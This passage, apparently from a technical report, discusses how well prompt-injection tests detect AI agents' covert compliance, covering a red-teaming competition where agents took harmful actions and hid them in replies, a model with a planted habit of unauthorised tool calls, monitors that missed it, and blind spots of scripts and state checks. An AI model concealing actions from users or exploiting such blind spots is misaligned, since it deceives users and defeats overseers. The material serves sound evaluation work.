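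The comparison with software is limited because an assistant's actions take effect as it works. If an error disappears before it reaches a program's output, the user still gets the right answer on that run, but a copied invoice has left the company even if the forwarding log is clean. The compiler study also compared complete output files with correct ones, whereas the forwarding script searches for only one kind of entry, so the study's 11.4% can't be used to estimate how much the script misses.

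### The 2026 red-teaming competition

In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants attacked agents in 41 scenarios over three weeks. The agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page, and could see the conversation so far.

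A program compared the agent's actions with the target action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. The reply had to score above 7 on each for the attack to succeed. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

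Counting harmful actions regardless of the reply would roughly double Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate and quadruple Claude Opus 4.5's. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus's reply met the criteria in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts.

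Models that resisted attacks better did not always disclose more when they failed. In Anthropic's Claude family, replies met the criteria less often as resistance improved, falling from 41.9% for Haiku 4.5 to 37.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Opus 4.5. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier, and its replies met the criteria more often (37.8% compared with 33.2%).

The attackers were trying to get agents to conceal their actions, so these percentages don't show how often an agent would hide an action if nobody wanted it hidden. Participants also saw each response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Someone who saw the agent openly report the harmful action had little reason to submit that attempt, so the competition probably missed some compliance and may have overstated the share that agents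 concealed.

"Concealment" also covered more than omitting the action. In the build-file example, a reply could earn full marks by describing the command as a helpful extra step. The user would know what the agent had done but not that a stranger had asked for it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) splits attack success rates by whether the final reply reports the action.

### Reading the whole transcript

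A tester could try to avoid the limits of a single marker by having a classifier or another model check the whole transcript. This works badly if the checker is designed to detect a different problem. Lai and colleagues tried it on training transcripts from a model with a planted habit of making unauthorised tool calls. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts, none of them for the planted calls. The calls looked like ordinary tool use, which Llama Guard was not built to flag.

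Lai and colleagues also wrote instructions for a language model to act as an auditor, and refined them several times. The best version flagged 22 responses and was right about one, a precision of 4.5%, so anyone relying on it would have spent most of their time on false alarms. Precision does not show how many planted calls the auditor missed. They think a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably catch the planted calls.

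### A marker without harm

Suppose the assistant follows an instruction in a hidden line to put a code word in its summary. Nobody is worse off, but this is compliance because the assistant acted on an instruction from someone with no authority over it. The script detects this kind of compliance.

The case is different if the marker appears for some other reason. The benchmark that Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list. Some legitimate tasks needed the same tools, so if an agent ignored the injection and queried a database for the user, the benchmark could still count the attack as successful. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs by tool name and then by what the agent had asked the tool to do. The success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%, because only three of the 56 runs flagged by tool name were successful attacks.

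*Confidently Wrong* corrects for such false alarms by running the same model on the same documents without an injection and subtracting the rate at which the marker still appears. This makes the overall rate more accurate but can't show which flagged runs were false alarms.

### Half-finished compliance

An agent may transfer money to an attacker's account but use the wrong subject line. AgentDojo's official check counts this as a failed attack because the agent didn't complete the attacker's full goal. Jia and colleagues added a broader measure, which counts any action that changes something and contains a detail from the attacker, such as an account number. They applied both measures to Qwen3-8B without reasoning, on banking tasks and tasks in a mock version of the messaging service Slack. They also varied where the list of available tools appeared in the prompt. The last column gives the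 share of cases counted by the broader measure that the official check missed.

| Tasks | Position of the tool list | Broad measure | Official check | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Usual | 48% | 34% | 29% |
| Slack | Usual | 68% | 60% | 12% |
| Banking | After the newest tool output | 29% | 19% | 34% |
| Slack | After the newest tool output | 54% | 35% | 35% |

Under the definition used here, the transfer is compliance, and it is covert relative to the official check. The share that this check missed nearly tripled on the Slack tasks when the tool list moved, although the check stayed the same. A detection rate measured in one setup may therefore be wrong for another. The broad measure is also a partial oracle, because an agent could help the attacker without using any of the details the measure searches for.

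### Silent refusal

An assistant can ignore the planted message and say nothing about it. This is a true pass, but the user sees the same ordinary summary as in a run where the assistant secretly copied the invoice.

Agents differ widely in how often they announce a refusal. The agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested almost never did. Of the runs that Ying and colleagues scored with fixed rules, 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6% (roughly 3,100 runs), the planted content reached the model but the record met the criteria for neither full nor partial compliance. Some of these were presumably silent refusals. Others may have been compliance that the rules missed, since the judging model found far more partial compliance than the rules did. Ying and colleagues suggest reviewing these runs.

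Such a review needs a record of what the agent did. Shaw had such records for an open model that an earlier evaluation had reported as obeying 62.8% of attacks. In the corrected test, the records showed that the model reached the planted content in 41 of 43 attacks and followed none of it. The original benchmark had saved only overall percentages, so nobody could check its passes later.

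## Why a failed probe proves more than a passed one

Suppose a company claims that its email assistant never acts on instructions in other people's messages. If the assistant forwards one invoice on instructions in a stranger's email, the claim is false, and later clean runs can't make it true. If the assistant gets through two hundred probes without forwarding anything, the claim may still be false, because the next message might succeed or the assistant might already have complied in a way the test doesn't detect.

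### From proof to odds

The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. A general law covers more cases than anyone can check, so observations can refute it but never prove it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software, where testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, allow a rare exception for programs simple enough to test on every input. An email assistant can't be tested this way, because strangers could write an endless variety of messages and the assistant may respond differently to the same message the second time.

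Lecture notes from the University of Washington call Dijkstra's observation accurate "but largely immaterial", because the purpose of testing is to build confidence. That seems fair, since a company deciding whether to use the assistant needs to know how much two hundred clean runs should reassure it, and doesn't need a proof that the assistant will never comply. Logic can't answer the company's question, because a million clean runs no more prove that the assistant will never comply than one does.

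The odds that the system complied in a single run are the probability that it did divided by the probability that it did not, so a 9% chance corresponds to odds of 9 to 91, or about 0.1. The detection rate, *d*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, determine how much the test result should change those odds. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the marker appears given that the system did not comply.

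- If the marker appears, multiply the odds by *d*/*f*.
- If it does not appear, multiply the odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*).

Statisticians call these factors likelihood ratios. Suppose a script misses half of all compliance and raises a false alarm in one out of a thousand runs without compliance, so *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.001. A marker multiplies the odds by 500, while the absence of a marker only halves them. If the assistant complies in 9% of runs, a marker raises the probability that it complied in a given run from 9% to 98%, while a clean result lowers it to 4.7%.

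| *d* | *f* | A marker multiplies the odds by | A pass divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 990 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 20 | 95 |

If *d* is larger than *f*, a failed probe is stronger evidence than a passed one exactly when false alarms are rarer than misses, meaning *f* is smaller than 1 − *d*. With *d* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.05, false alarms are more common than misses, so a pass is the stronger evidence.

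An oracle's rejections are usually correct, or a tester can make them so. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, assume that an oracle never rejects a correct run, because people normally find and fix that kind of mistake. People look into rejected runs but rarely into approved ones. Bertolino and Strigini call the detection rate the oracle's "coverage" and observe that most authors set it to 1. They think this may be reasonable when a person examines each of a few results. Thousands of tests need an automated oracle, though, which is usually partial.

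The gap is wider when the question is about the system rather than a single run. Under the script with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.001, an assistant that complies in 5% of probes produces a marker in about 2.6% of runs, and one that never complies produces a marker in 0.1%. One marker therefore multiplies the odds that the tester has the assistant that sometimes complies by 26. One pass lowers those odds by only 2.5%, so it would take 129 passes to cancel out a single marker.

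### The zero-failure bound

Each pass is weak evidence, but passes add up. Let θ (theta) be the share of probes in which the system complies. If there are no false alarms and the probes are independent for fixed θ and *d*, each probe produces a marker with probability θ*d*, and the probability of *n* clean probes in a row is (1 − θ*d*)ⁿ.

If θ*d* were large, a long clean run would be an unlikely piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject every value of θ*d* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − θ*d*)ⁿ equals 0.05, and solving for it gives the 95% upper limit:

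θ*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give the same formula for any confidence level. Their version has no *d* because they assume the tester notices every failure.

After 300 clean probes, the limit on θ*d* is about 1%. The company wants a limit on θ, so the tester has to divide by the detection rate, *d*.

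| Detection rate | Limit on θ after 200 clean probes | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | None | 99% | 10% |

A script that catches one case of compliance in a hundred can pass an assistant 300 times even if the assistant obeys nearly every planted message. Passing 3,000 probes would lower the upper limit on the assistant's compliance rate to 10%, which is still of little use.

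The 95% describes the method. A tester who used it on many systems would set the limit too low for at most 5% of them. The probability that this particular assistant's rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Bertolino and Strigini object to confidence levels for this reason, since two programs can get the same level even though a reasonable person would trust one of them much more.

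The bound also depends on the mix of probes. Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, sets for this kind of calculation. The tests must be independent and follow the same distribution as real use, and there must be "an adequate mechanism" for detecting any failure. There must also be more than 100 tests, with no failures.

Bishop and Povyakalo show what happens when the mix of tests doesn't match real use. They take 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five kinds of demand. If real use has the same mix, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 0.1%. But one kind of demand received only six tests, 0.2% of the total. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real use, the limit rises to about 4%. Another 300 failure-free tests of that kind lower it to about 0.2%. A tester who plants nearly all the hostile instructions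 in emails and only six in calendar invitations has the same problem if real attackers prefer invitations.

### A reactor test with a reliable oracle

Nuclear engineers have applied the zero-failure bound to safety software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test of software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Each test case, or demand, consisted of simulated sensor readings that required a shutdown. The design allowed the software to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The plan called for 5,000 demands, and 4,603 without a failure would be enough to establish that rate with 99% confidence.

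Everyone involved accepted that they could judge each outcome correctly, which makes the detection rate 1. Bishop and colleagues do the same calculation and explicitly assume that the oracle reports a failure if and only if there was one. This assumption is fairly modest in a reactor test. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that the right response is relatively easy to determine because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown.

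The reactor test counts anything other than the required shutdown as a failure, so an unforeseen malfunction is still likely to show up. The email assistant's script will probably miss an unforeseen form of compliance, because it passes anything other than the expected forwarding request. It would therefore be a mistake to use the reactor test's figure of 4,603 without its oracle. If the oracle caught only half of all failures, 4,603 demands with no detected failure would support a limit of only 1 in 500, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 would require about 9,200.

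Littlewood and Wright also call independence "an idealisation", although a reasonable one for the reactor, where real demands are far apart in time and the system restarts after each shutdown. Safety probes are often less independent. Three hundred rewordings of one planted message may all fail to persuade the assistant for the same reason, in which case they provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks.

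Even with a perfect oracle, 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is anywhere from 0.001 to certain failure, so Littlewood and Wright warn against treating 0.001 as the true rate. Bishop and colleagues calculate the worst case. If there is a 99% probability that the system fails once in a thousand demands and a 1% probability that it always fails, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the system always fails.

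### The covert part drops out

So far we have assumed that the tester knows the detection rate. To see what the clean results themselves contribute, we split the compliance rate θ into two parts. Let θₒ be the share of probes in which the system complies and produces the marker, and let θ꜀ be the share in which it complies without producing the marker. Then θ = θₒ + θ꜀, and the detection rate is θₒ/θ.

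With no false alarms, a probe comes up clean with probability 1 − θₒ, so *n* probes all come up clean with probability (1 − θₒ)ⁿ. This probability does not depend on θ꜀. Statisticians would call θ꜀ unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can distinguish one value of it from another.

An assistant that ignores every planted message will pass the forwarding test every time, whether it is run two hundred times or two million. So will an assistant that always copies the invoice into a reply to the sender but never uses the forwarding tool. The likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 after every probe, so a tester who thought them equally likely at the start should still think so at the end.

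This is consistent with the table above, where 300 clean probes limited *total* compliance to 5% when *d* was 0.2, because the limit on the covert part came entirely from the value of *d*. Assuming that the script catches at least a fifth of all compliance means assuming at most four covert cases for every overt one. The probes limit overt compliance to 1%, so the assumption limits covert compliance to about 4%. Without the assumption, covert compliance could be anything up to about 99%.

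So the tester needs evidence about *d* from a source other than the passes, such as runs in which the system is known to comply. The evidence must also be about this system in this setup, because even moving the list of tools within the prompt changed how much compliance AgentDojo's official check missed.

### A floor under the doubt

The same problem limits how far clean results can lower the probability that a system is unsafe. Suppose that, before any testing, an assistant chosen at random has a 10% chance of being unsafe because it obeys strangers. Half of the unsafe assistants sometimes leave a marker by using the forwarding tool when they obey, and the other half never leave one.

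Out of 1,000 such assistants, 900 are safe, 50 are unsafe and sometimes leave a marker, and 50 are unsafe and never do. Repeated probing eventually catches the 50 that sometimes leave a marker. Of the 950 assistants left with perfect records, 50 (5.3%) are unsafe, and more probes of the same kind can't lower that share.

The probability reaches this floor quickly. If the 50 catchable assistants produce a marker in 2% of probes, the chance that an assistant with a clean record is unsafe falls from 10% to 7.0% after 50 probes, 5.9% after 100 and 5.3% after 300. A tester who ran another 10,000 would learn almost nothing about the remaining risk, because almost all the unsafe assistants with clean records would be ones this script can't catch.

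The floor depends on both starting figures. If only a tenth of the unsafe assistants never left a marker, the floor would be 1.1%. If half of all assistants were unsafe and half of those never left a marker, it would be 33%. Nobody has good figures for either share. The calculation shows why more clean probes may not be worth collecting, but it doesn't show how dangerous a tested assistant is.

Researchers in software reliability reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s. The usual way to measure reliability was to run a program on many test cases, count the failures, and calculate an upper limit on the failure probability, even when the count was zero. Most analyses assumed that testers would observe every failure. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found that when some failures go unobserved, anyone who uses the conventional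 calculation will be overconfident in the result.

Ammann and colleagues found that a tester can still support a very low limit on the failure probability with imperfect error detection, even a limit as low as critical systems require. But the tester can't necessarily raise the confidence in that limit as high as desired without very strong assumptions about how well the test detects errors. They thought such assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice. They concluded that this kind of testing is likely to be useful only where nobody needs very high confidence, and they kept that conclusion in the journal version, *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing* (1994).

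The thousand assistants illustrate the difference, though the example is much simpler than a general analysis. After enough clean probes, the tester can be 94.7% sure that the assistant complies in fewer than one probe in a thousand. More probes lower that limit to one in a million and beyond, but the tester's confidence stays at 94.7%.

Doubt about the oracle has the same effect as doubt about the system. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model an expert who isn't sure the oracle is correct. They pessimistically assume that a defective oracle approves everything. As clean tests accumulate, the expert's remaining doubt levels off, because a defective oracle would have produced the same clean record.

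The remaining doubt depends heavily on whether the oracle's errors coincide with other errors. In one example, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The software passes 4,602 tests and a formal check against the specification. The probability that it fails more than once in a thousand demands is 0.02% if the oracle is still right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is wrong in exactly those cases. Something similar may happen when the same person writes an assistant's security policy and its test script. If that person never considered that an invoice could be sent out in a reply, neither the policy nor the script will cover it.

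### When a pass is evidence

One could object that this argument gives the clean result too little weight. If the assistant habitually forwarded invoices to strangers, two hundred probes would very probably have caught it.

The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used the familiar slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as the title of a short 1995 article about clinical trials. Doctors often took a trial that found no significant difference as proof that a treatment made no difference, when the trial was too small to detect one. Small safety tests have the same weakness. After ten clean probes, the 95% upper limit on the compliance rate is still 26%, even if the script never misses a case of compliance.

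A pass from any script that detects compliance better than chance is still some evidence that the system did not comply, so the slogan is wrong if taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober analyses such cases by comparing likelihoods. On this analysis, a pass is evidence of non-compliance if it is more probable when the system did not comply than when it did. This holds whenever *d* is greater than *f*, and the strength of the evidence depends on *d*.

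Repeated passes can add up to strong evidence that an assistant never complies. Suppose the only two possibilities are an assistant that never complies and one that produces a marker of compliance in 2% of probes. After 300 passes, the odds in favour of the first are more than 400 times what they were before testing. This reasoning works when the tester knows what compliance would look like and has a reasonable chance of seeing it in each probe.

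A passed probe is not evidence against compliance if the marker had no chance to appear. Most attacks in the benchmark that Shaw audited never reached the agent, so a pass on one of those was equally likely whether or not the agent would have obeyed. The same problem arises when the system complies only in ways the script doesn't check. A tester can argue that an assistant willing to leak an invoice in a reply would eventually forward one too. This is plausible for some systems, and if it is true, a log with no forwarded invoices is evidence against covert compliance. But that argument depends on the two behaviors going together, and the passes are not evidence that they do.

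Under some prior beliefs, a very long run of tests without a failure can lower confidence in a system. Littlewood and Wright found an example by numerical search, in which a hypothetical expert starts out 99.6% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands. After 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%.

In the example, the expert expects a system built to a correct specification to fail about once in 2,500 demands, or about seven times in 17,921 tests. When no failures appear, the expert's probability that the oracle is defective rises from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believes that a defective oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and that a system built to a wrong specification probably fails often, so the clean result makes the expert less confident that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Wright don't say that real experts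 hold such beliefs. They also prove that, in their model, clean tests can never reduce confidence that a system is *perfect*, because a perfect system always passes.

It is still reasonable to be suspicious when no markers appear. Suppose a tester knows that similar assistants obey about one planted message in fifty. Two hundred probes with a reliable script should then produce about four markers, and the chance of seeing none is less than 2%. If none appear, the assistant may be better than its competitors, but the script may also be searching the wrong log, or the planted messages may never have arrived. Both faults are common enough that the tester should check for them before reporting the result.

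### When a failed probe misleads

The case for trusting failures assumed that the false-alarm rate, *f*, is close to zero, but even a small rate matters over a long test. With *f* = 0.001, a perfectly safe assistant has a 26% chance of producing at least one marker in 300 probes, and a 95% chance in 3,000. A rule that rejects any assistant with a single marker would then reject nearly every safe one in the longer test, so adding probes would make the rule stricter without making it more accurate.

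Some markers have far higher false-alarm rates. In Shaw's audit, 53 of the 56 runs flagged by tool name were false alarms. The attack failed in 255 runs overall, so *f* was about 21%. Even if the tool-name check caught every successful attack, a flag would multiply the odds that the attack had succeeded by only about five, compared with 500 for the script with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.001.

This problem is much easier to fix than covert compliance. When a probe fails, the tester can read the transcript to see what the system did and often why. There are usually few enough failures to read them all, as Shaw could with 56. Reading several thousand passes takes far more work, and the reader wouldn't know what to look for.

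How much a genuine failure matters depends on the claim being tested. One failure disproves the claim that the assistant *never* complies, but few companies need that claim. If 200 probes produce one marker, and there are no false alarms, the true marker rate could be anywhere from roughly 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 40. This result therefore doesn't settle whether the assistant complies less than once in a hundred times.

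In the reactor case, 4,603 demands without a failure were enough to show with 99% confidence that the software failed at most once in a thousand demands. If the software fails once, the total rises by 2,033 to 6,636, with no other failures allowed. The regulator would not have accepted a longer test alone. Littlewood and Wright explain that, for a system this critical, the regulator would insist that the engineers remove any fault the test revealed, whatever the statistics showed about the overall failure rate.

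Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test after such a repair can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the engineers built the system poorly. By their calculation, after a failure on the 1,000th demand, the next test should be 5,635 demands long instead of the first test's 4,602. (The first test is one demand shorter here because they use a slightly different statistical method.) After a failure on the last demand, the next test should be only 2,033 demands long. Their rule assumes that the repair adds no new fault.

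Any system with some chance of passing a test will eventually pass if people keep retesting it. This is a danger when developers patch a model after each failure and run the same safety test again. An assistant that produces a marker in 1% of probes has about a 5% chance of producing none in 300 probes. If the patches change nothing, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 such attempts. A report that covers only the last attempt will describe 300 clean probes and omit the earlier failures.

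A failed probe can prove compliance but be only weak evidence that the assistant would cause harm. An assistant that prints a stranger's code word might not send money to a stranger. Suppose 90% of assistants that would make the transfer also print the code word, and so do 60% of those that would not. Seeing the code word then multiplies the odds that an assistant would make the transfer by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

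Those percentages are invented, but the agents in the Tencent assessment by Ying and colleagues did obey requests for a string far more often than requests for a harmful action. Many of their failures on the string tests therefore had no matching failure on the action tests. A pass on a code-word probe is also weak evidence about harm, because an assistant may ignore a pointless request to print a word and still follow an instruction that looks like part of its job.

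## Implicit oracles and wider observation

More clean runs can't reveal compliance that a script doesn't check for, but the tester can look in more places. The email assistant's tester could examine the whole mailbox rather than one tool's log, plant something there that no legitimate task would involve touching, or examine the model's internals. Software testers have been expanding what they check in this way for decades, starting with crashes, the most obvious sign of trouble.

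### Crashes and fuzzing

An implicit oracle needs no specification because it looks for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash, a hang (in which the program stops responding), or a write to memory outside the area the program reserved. Barr and colleagues point out, however, that a crash may be the desired result in a system built to find crashes.

Fuzzing depends on implicit oracles. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and reports the ones that make it crash. Nobody could work out the correct output for a million random files, but fuzzing doesn't require it, because "don't crash" applies to almost any input. But a fuzzer detects only faults that disturb the running program. Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) note in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* that silent faults in what a program computes can stay invisible. A payroll program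 that underpays everyone by 3% could get through any amount of fuzzing without crashing.

Covert compliance is usually silent in the same way. An assistant that copies an invoice into a reply uses a permitted tool, fills in the arguments correctly and finishes normally. An oracle that checks only for crashes and malformed tool requests will detect almost none of this compliance.

### How a memory sanitizer works

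Many memory errors are silent too, but engineers can turn them into crashes. C and C++ programs reserve blocks of memory and then read and write them by address, but the language doesn't check that an address lies inside the right block. If a program reserves ten bytes and writes an eleventh, the write often succeeds and overwrites whatever is stored next. The program may crash much later in unrelated code, give a wrong answer, or show no effect. In Voas's terms, the fault has executed and infected the data, but the error may never propagate to the output.

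Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, describe a tool that stops the program at the moment of the bad write. It works like this:

1. The tool sets aside an eighth of the program's address space as "shadow memory". Each shadow byte describes eight ordinary bytes. A 0 means the program may use all eight, a number from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, and a negative number means it may use none.
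2. Whenever the program reserves a block, the tool leaves a strip of unused memory on each side, called a redzone, and marks it as forbidden. It does the same around variables.
3. During compilation, the tool inserts a check before the program's reads and writes. The check looks up the shadow byte for the address. If the address is forbidden, the check prints a report and stops the program.
4. When the program releases a block, the tool marks the whole block as forbidden and keeps it out of use for a while. Any late attempt to use the old address then sets off the same alarm.

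In the ten-byte example, the block's shadow bytes are 0 and 2. The eleventh byte is the third in its group of eight, and only the first two are usable, so the program stops.

The checks slow a program by 73% on average. Serebryany and colleagues used the tool to find more than 300 unknown bugs in the Chromium browser, and they report no false alarms except a few early kinds, which they fixed. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), the tool detects many unsafe accesses that would not have crashed the original program. A fuzzer can therefore find far more bugs with the same simple oracle.

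The tool still misses some memory errors. A write can land past a redzone in another valid block. In one of Serebryany and colleagues' examples, a program reserves 100 bytes, writes to position 500, and may hit a neighbouring block of 1,000 bytes. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) also lists overflows from one part of an object into another and reads of memory that the program never filled in. The tool checks only what happens during the test, whereas a formal proof of memory safety covers every possible run. It would also report no error in the payroll program if that program uses memory correctly.

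Two parts of this design are useful for testing AI agents. The tool tracks all the program's memory instead of just its output, and it creates areas of memory that correct code has no reason to access. A tester can likewise examine everything in the mailbox and plant objects that an honest assistant has no reason to use.

### Checking the mailbox instead of the reply

AgentDojo evaluates agents by the state of their environment. Debenedetti and colleagues represent each environment as a set of data objects, so the office environment consists of an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The agent reads and changes these objects through its tools. Some stored texts contain placeholders, which the test fills with injected instructions. For each user task, a function checks whether the agent completed it by comparing the environment before and after the run and examining the agent's answer. A similar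 function checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code for these decisions instead of a language model. They reasoned that an injection strong enough to take over the agent might also take over a judging model.

For the email assistant, a state check could list every message that left the mailbox during the run and search each one for the invoice, whichever tool sent it. This would catch the invoice copied into a reply, which the forwarding script misses. Another check could look for urgent emails that the assistant marked as read and left out of its summary. Searching the assistant's answer for a suspicious phrase would catch neither problem, because the user gets an ordinary summary in both cases.

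A snapshot taken at the end of a run can miss an action that the agent later reversed, such as sending the invoice and then deleting the sent copy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the emails the agent sent and the tool calls it made during the run, including their arguments.

State checks can also miss half-finished compliance, so *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a relaxed count that includes attempts. In the paper's tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default prompt, no attack succeeded, but this result was misleading because the transcripts showed that the agent often put off vague financial requests. The experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act, so that its hesitation would not be mistaken for resistance.

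A state check cannot catch harm that consists only of a wrong judgement. If a planted message persuades the assistant to tell the user that a forged invoice is genuine, the mailbox looks the same as it would after an honest answer. Such attacks may also be easier. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), attackers had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. Against Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the goal was only to change the agent's answer, compared with 7.90% where the goal was to change something in the application. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 81.43% and 28.52%.

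Harm can also happen outside the recorded state. Suppose the assistant opens a web address that contains the invoice number. The site's owner now has the number, but nothing in the mailbox has changed.

### Errors in the checks

A state check is a program, and recent audits have found many faulty ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judged outcomes. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, because some tasks were deliberately impossible and doing nothing counted as the right response. Security tests also reward inaction, since an agent that does nothing never carries out the attacker's goal. Testers should therefore also report how often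 the agent completes the user's task.

Zhu and colleagues advise testers to check the parts of the state that the task should not change as well as the parts it should. This is the best general protection against forms of compliance that nobody predicted. A tester who compares the whole mailbox before and after the test can investigate any change that the user's request does not explain.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all the cases on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the benchmark's check had failed to detect it. In another seven, the task was broken. These were ordinary user tasks, but a security check looks for the attacker's goal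 in much the same way, so the same mistake would record a successful attack as a passed probe.

The error rate depended on the kind of check. Checks on the final state of a virtual computer missed a completed task in 8 of 57 runs, usually because the agent had found a valid solution that the check did not allow for. Checks on answers, web addresses and page contents missed 5 of 23 in one benchmark. Checks on specific records in business software made no detected mistakes in 24 runs, although with so few runs the true error rate could still be up to about 12%. Dong and colleagues did not audit runs scored as successes, so their figures do not measure how often checks wrongly reported success.

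A correct check can still give the wrong result if the simulated tools don't work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared tool descriptions with the underlying code and found that at least five of the 25 AgentDojo tools that change the environment did not match their descriptions. The tool for inviting someone to a Slack workspace asks for an email address but ignores it, so the state is the same whether the agent entered a colleague's address or a stranger's. The tool for editing a scheduled payment can make it recurring but can't stop it recurring, and reports success either way. If an agent obeyed a planted message to stop a payment recurring, nothing would change, and the agent would pass a state check.

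The same audit found a medical benchmark whose software reported that agents' changes to patient records had been "executed successfully" when it had changed nothing. The grader treated this message as evidence that the agent had succeeded. The benchmark's scores for such tasks therefore measure whether the agent requested the right change, not whether the records changed. That would be acceptable in a test of compliance, where the request itself counts as compliance. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any of these defects altered a published score.

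The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of AgentDojo, fixed bugs in the tasks, and the original now includes most of the fixes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a different flaw, in which the injected text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the contents of a bill the user had asked it to pay, so an agent that ignored the injection still could not do its job. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists incomplete coverage and wrong tolerances among the common faults in scoring scripts, and either can hide compliance.

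### Planted credentials

A planted credential is a fake password or key that sets off an alarm when someone uses it. It is the closest counterpart to a redzone, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea under the name "honeytokens", a term that included fake accounts and database records. Juels and Rivest later proposed storing decoy passwords alongside real ones, so that a thief who tried a decoy would alert the server.

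A tester could put a fake banking password in the mock inbox and watch for attempts to log in with it. Because the check happens at the bank's login page, it can detect a leak through any channel, including one the tester didn't think to record. It misses the leak if the attacker receives the password but never tries it.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance of an alarm. Suppose an agent can see *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and an attacker who can't tell them apart makes it leak one at random. If the detector misses a leaked fake with probability β, then

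P(alarm) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

With two real credentials, eight fakes and a 5% miss rate, the chance of an alarm is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Chauhan and Revankar call this a modelling assumption, not a security theorem. If a label or other clue reveals which credential works, the attacker can go straight to it, and the chance of an alarm can fall to almost nothing no matter how many fakes there are.

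*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) shows how much the position of the bait matters in an experiment where small language models attacked a mock database. In two exploratory sessions, a model ignored every decoy because a debugging page had leaked a real key, which it used to export the protected records. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one. With the fake key in place, another model set off the alarm in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the model read the page with the fake key but submitted a key that the system did not recognise, so the alarm did not go off.

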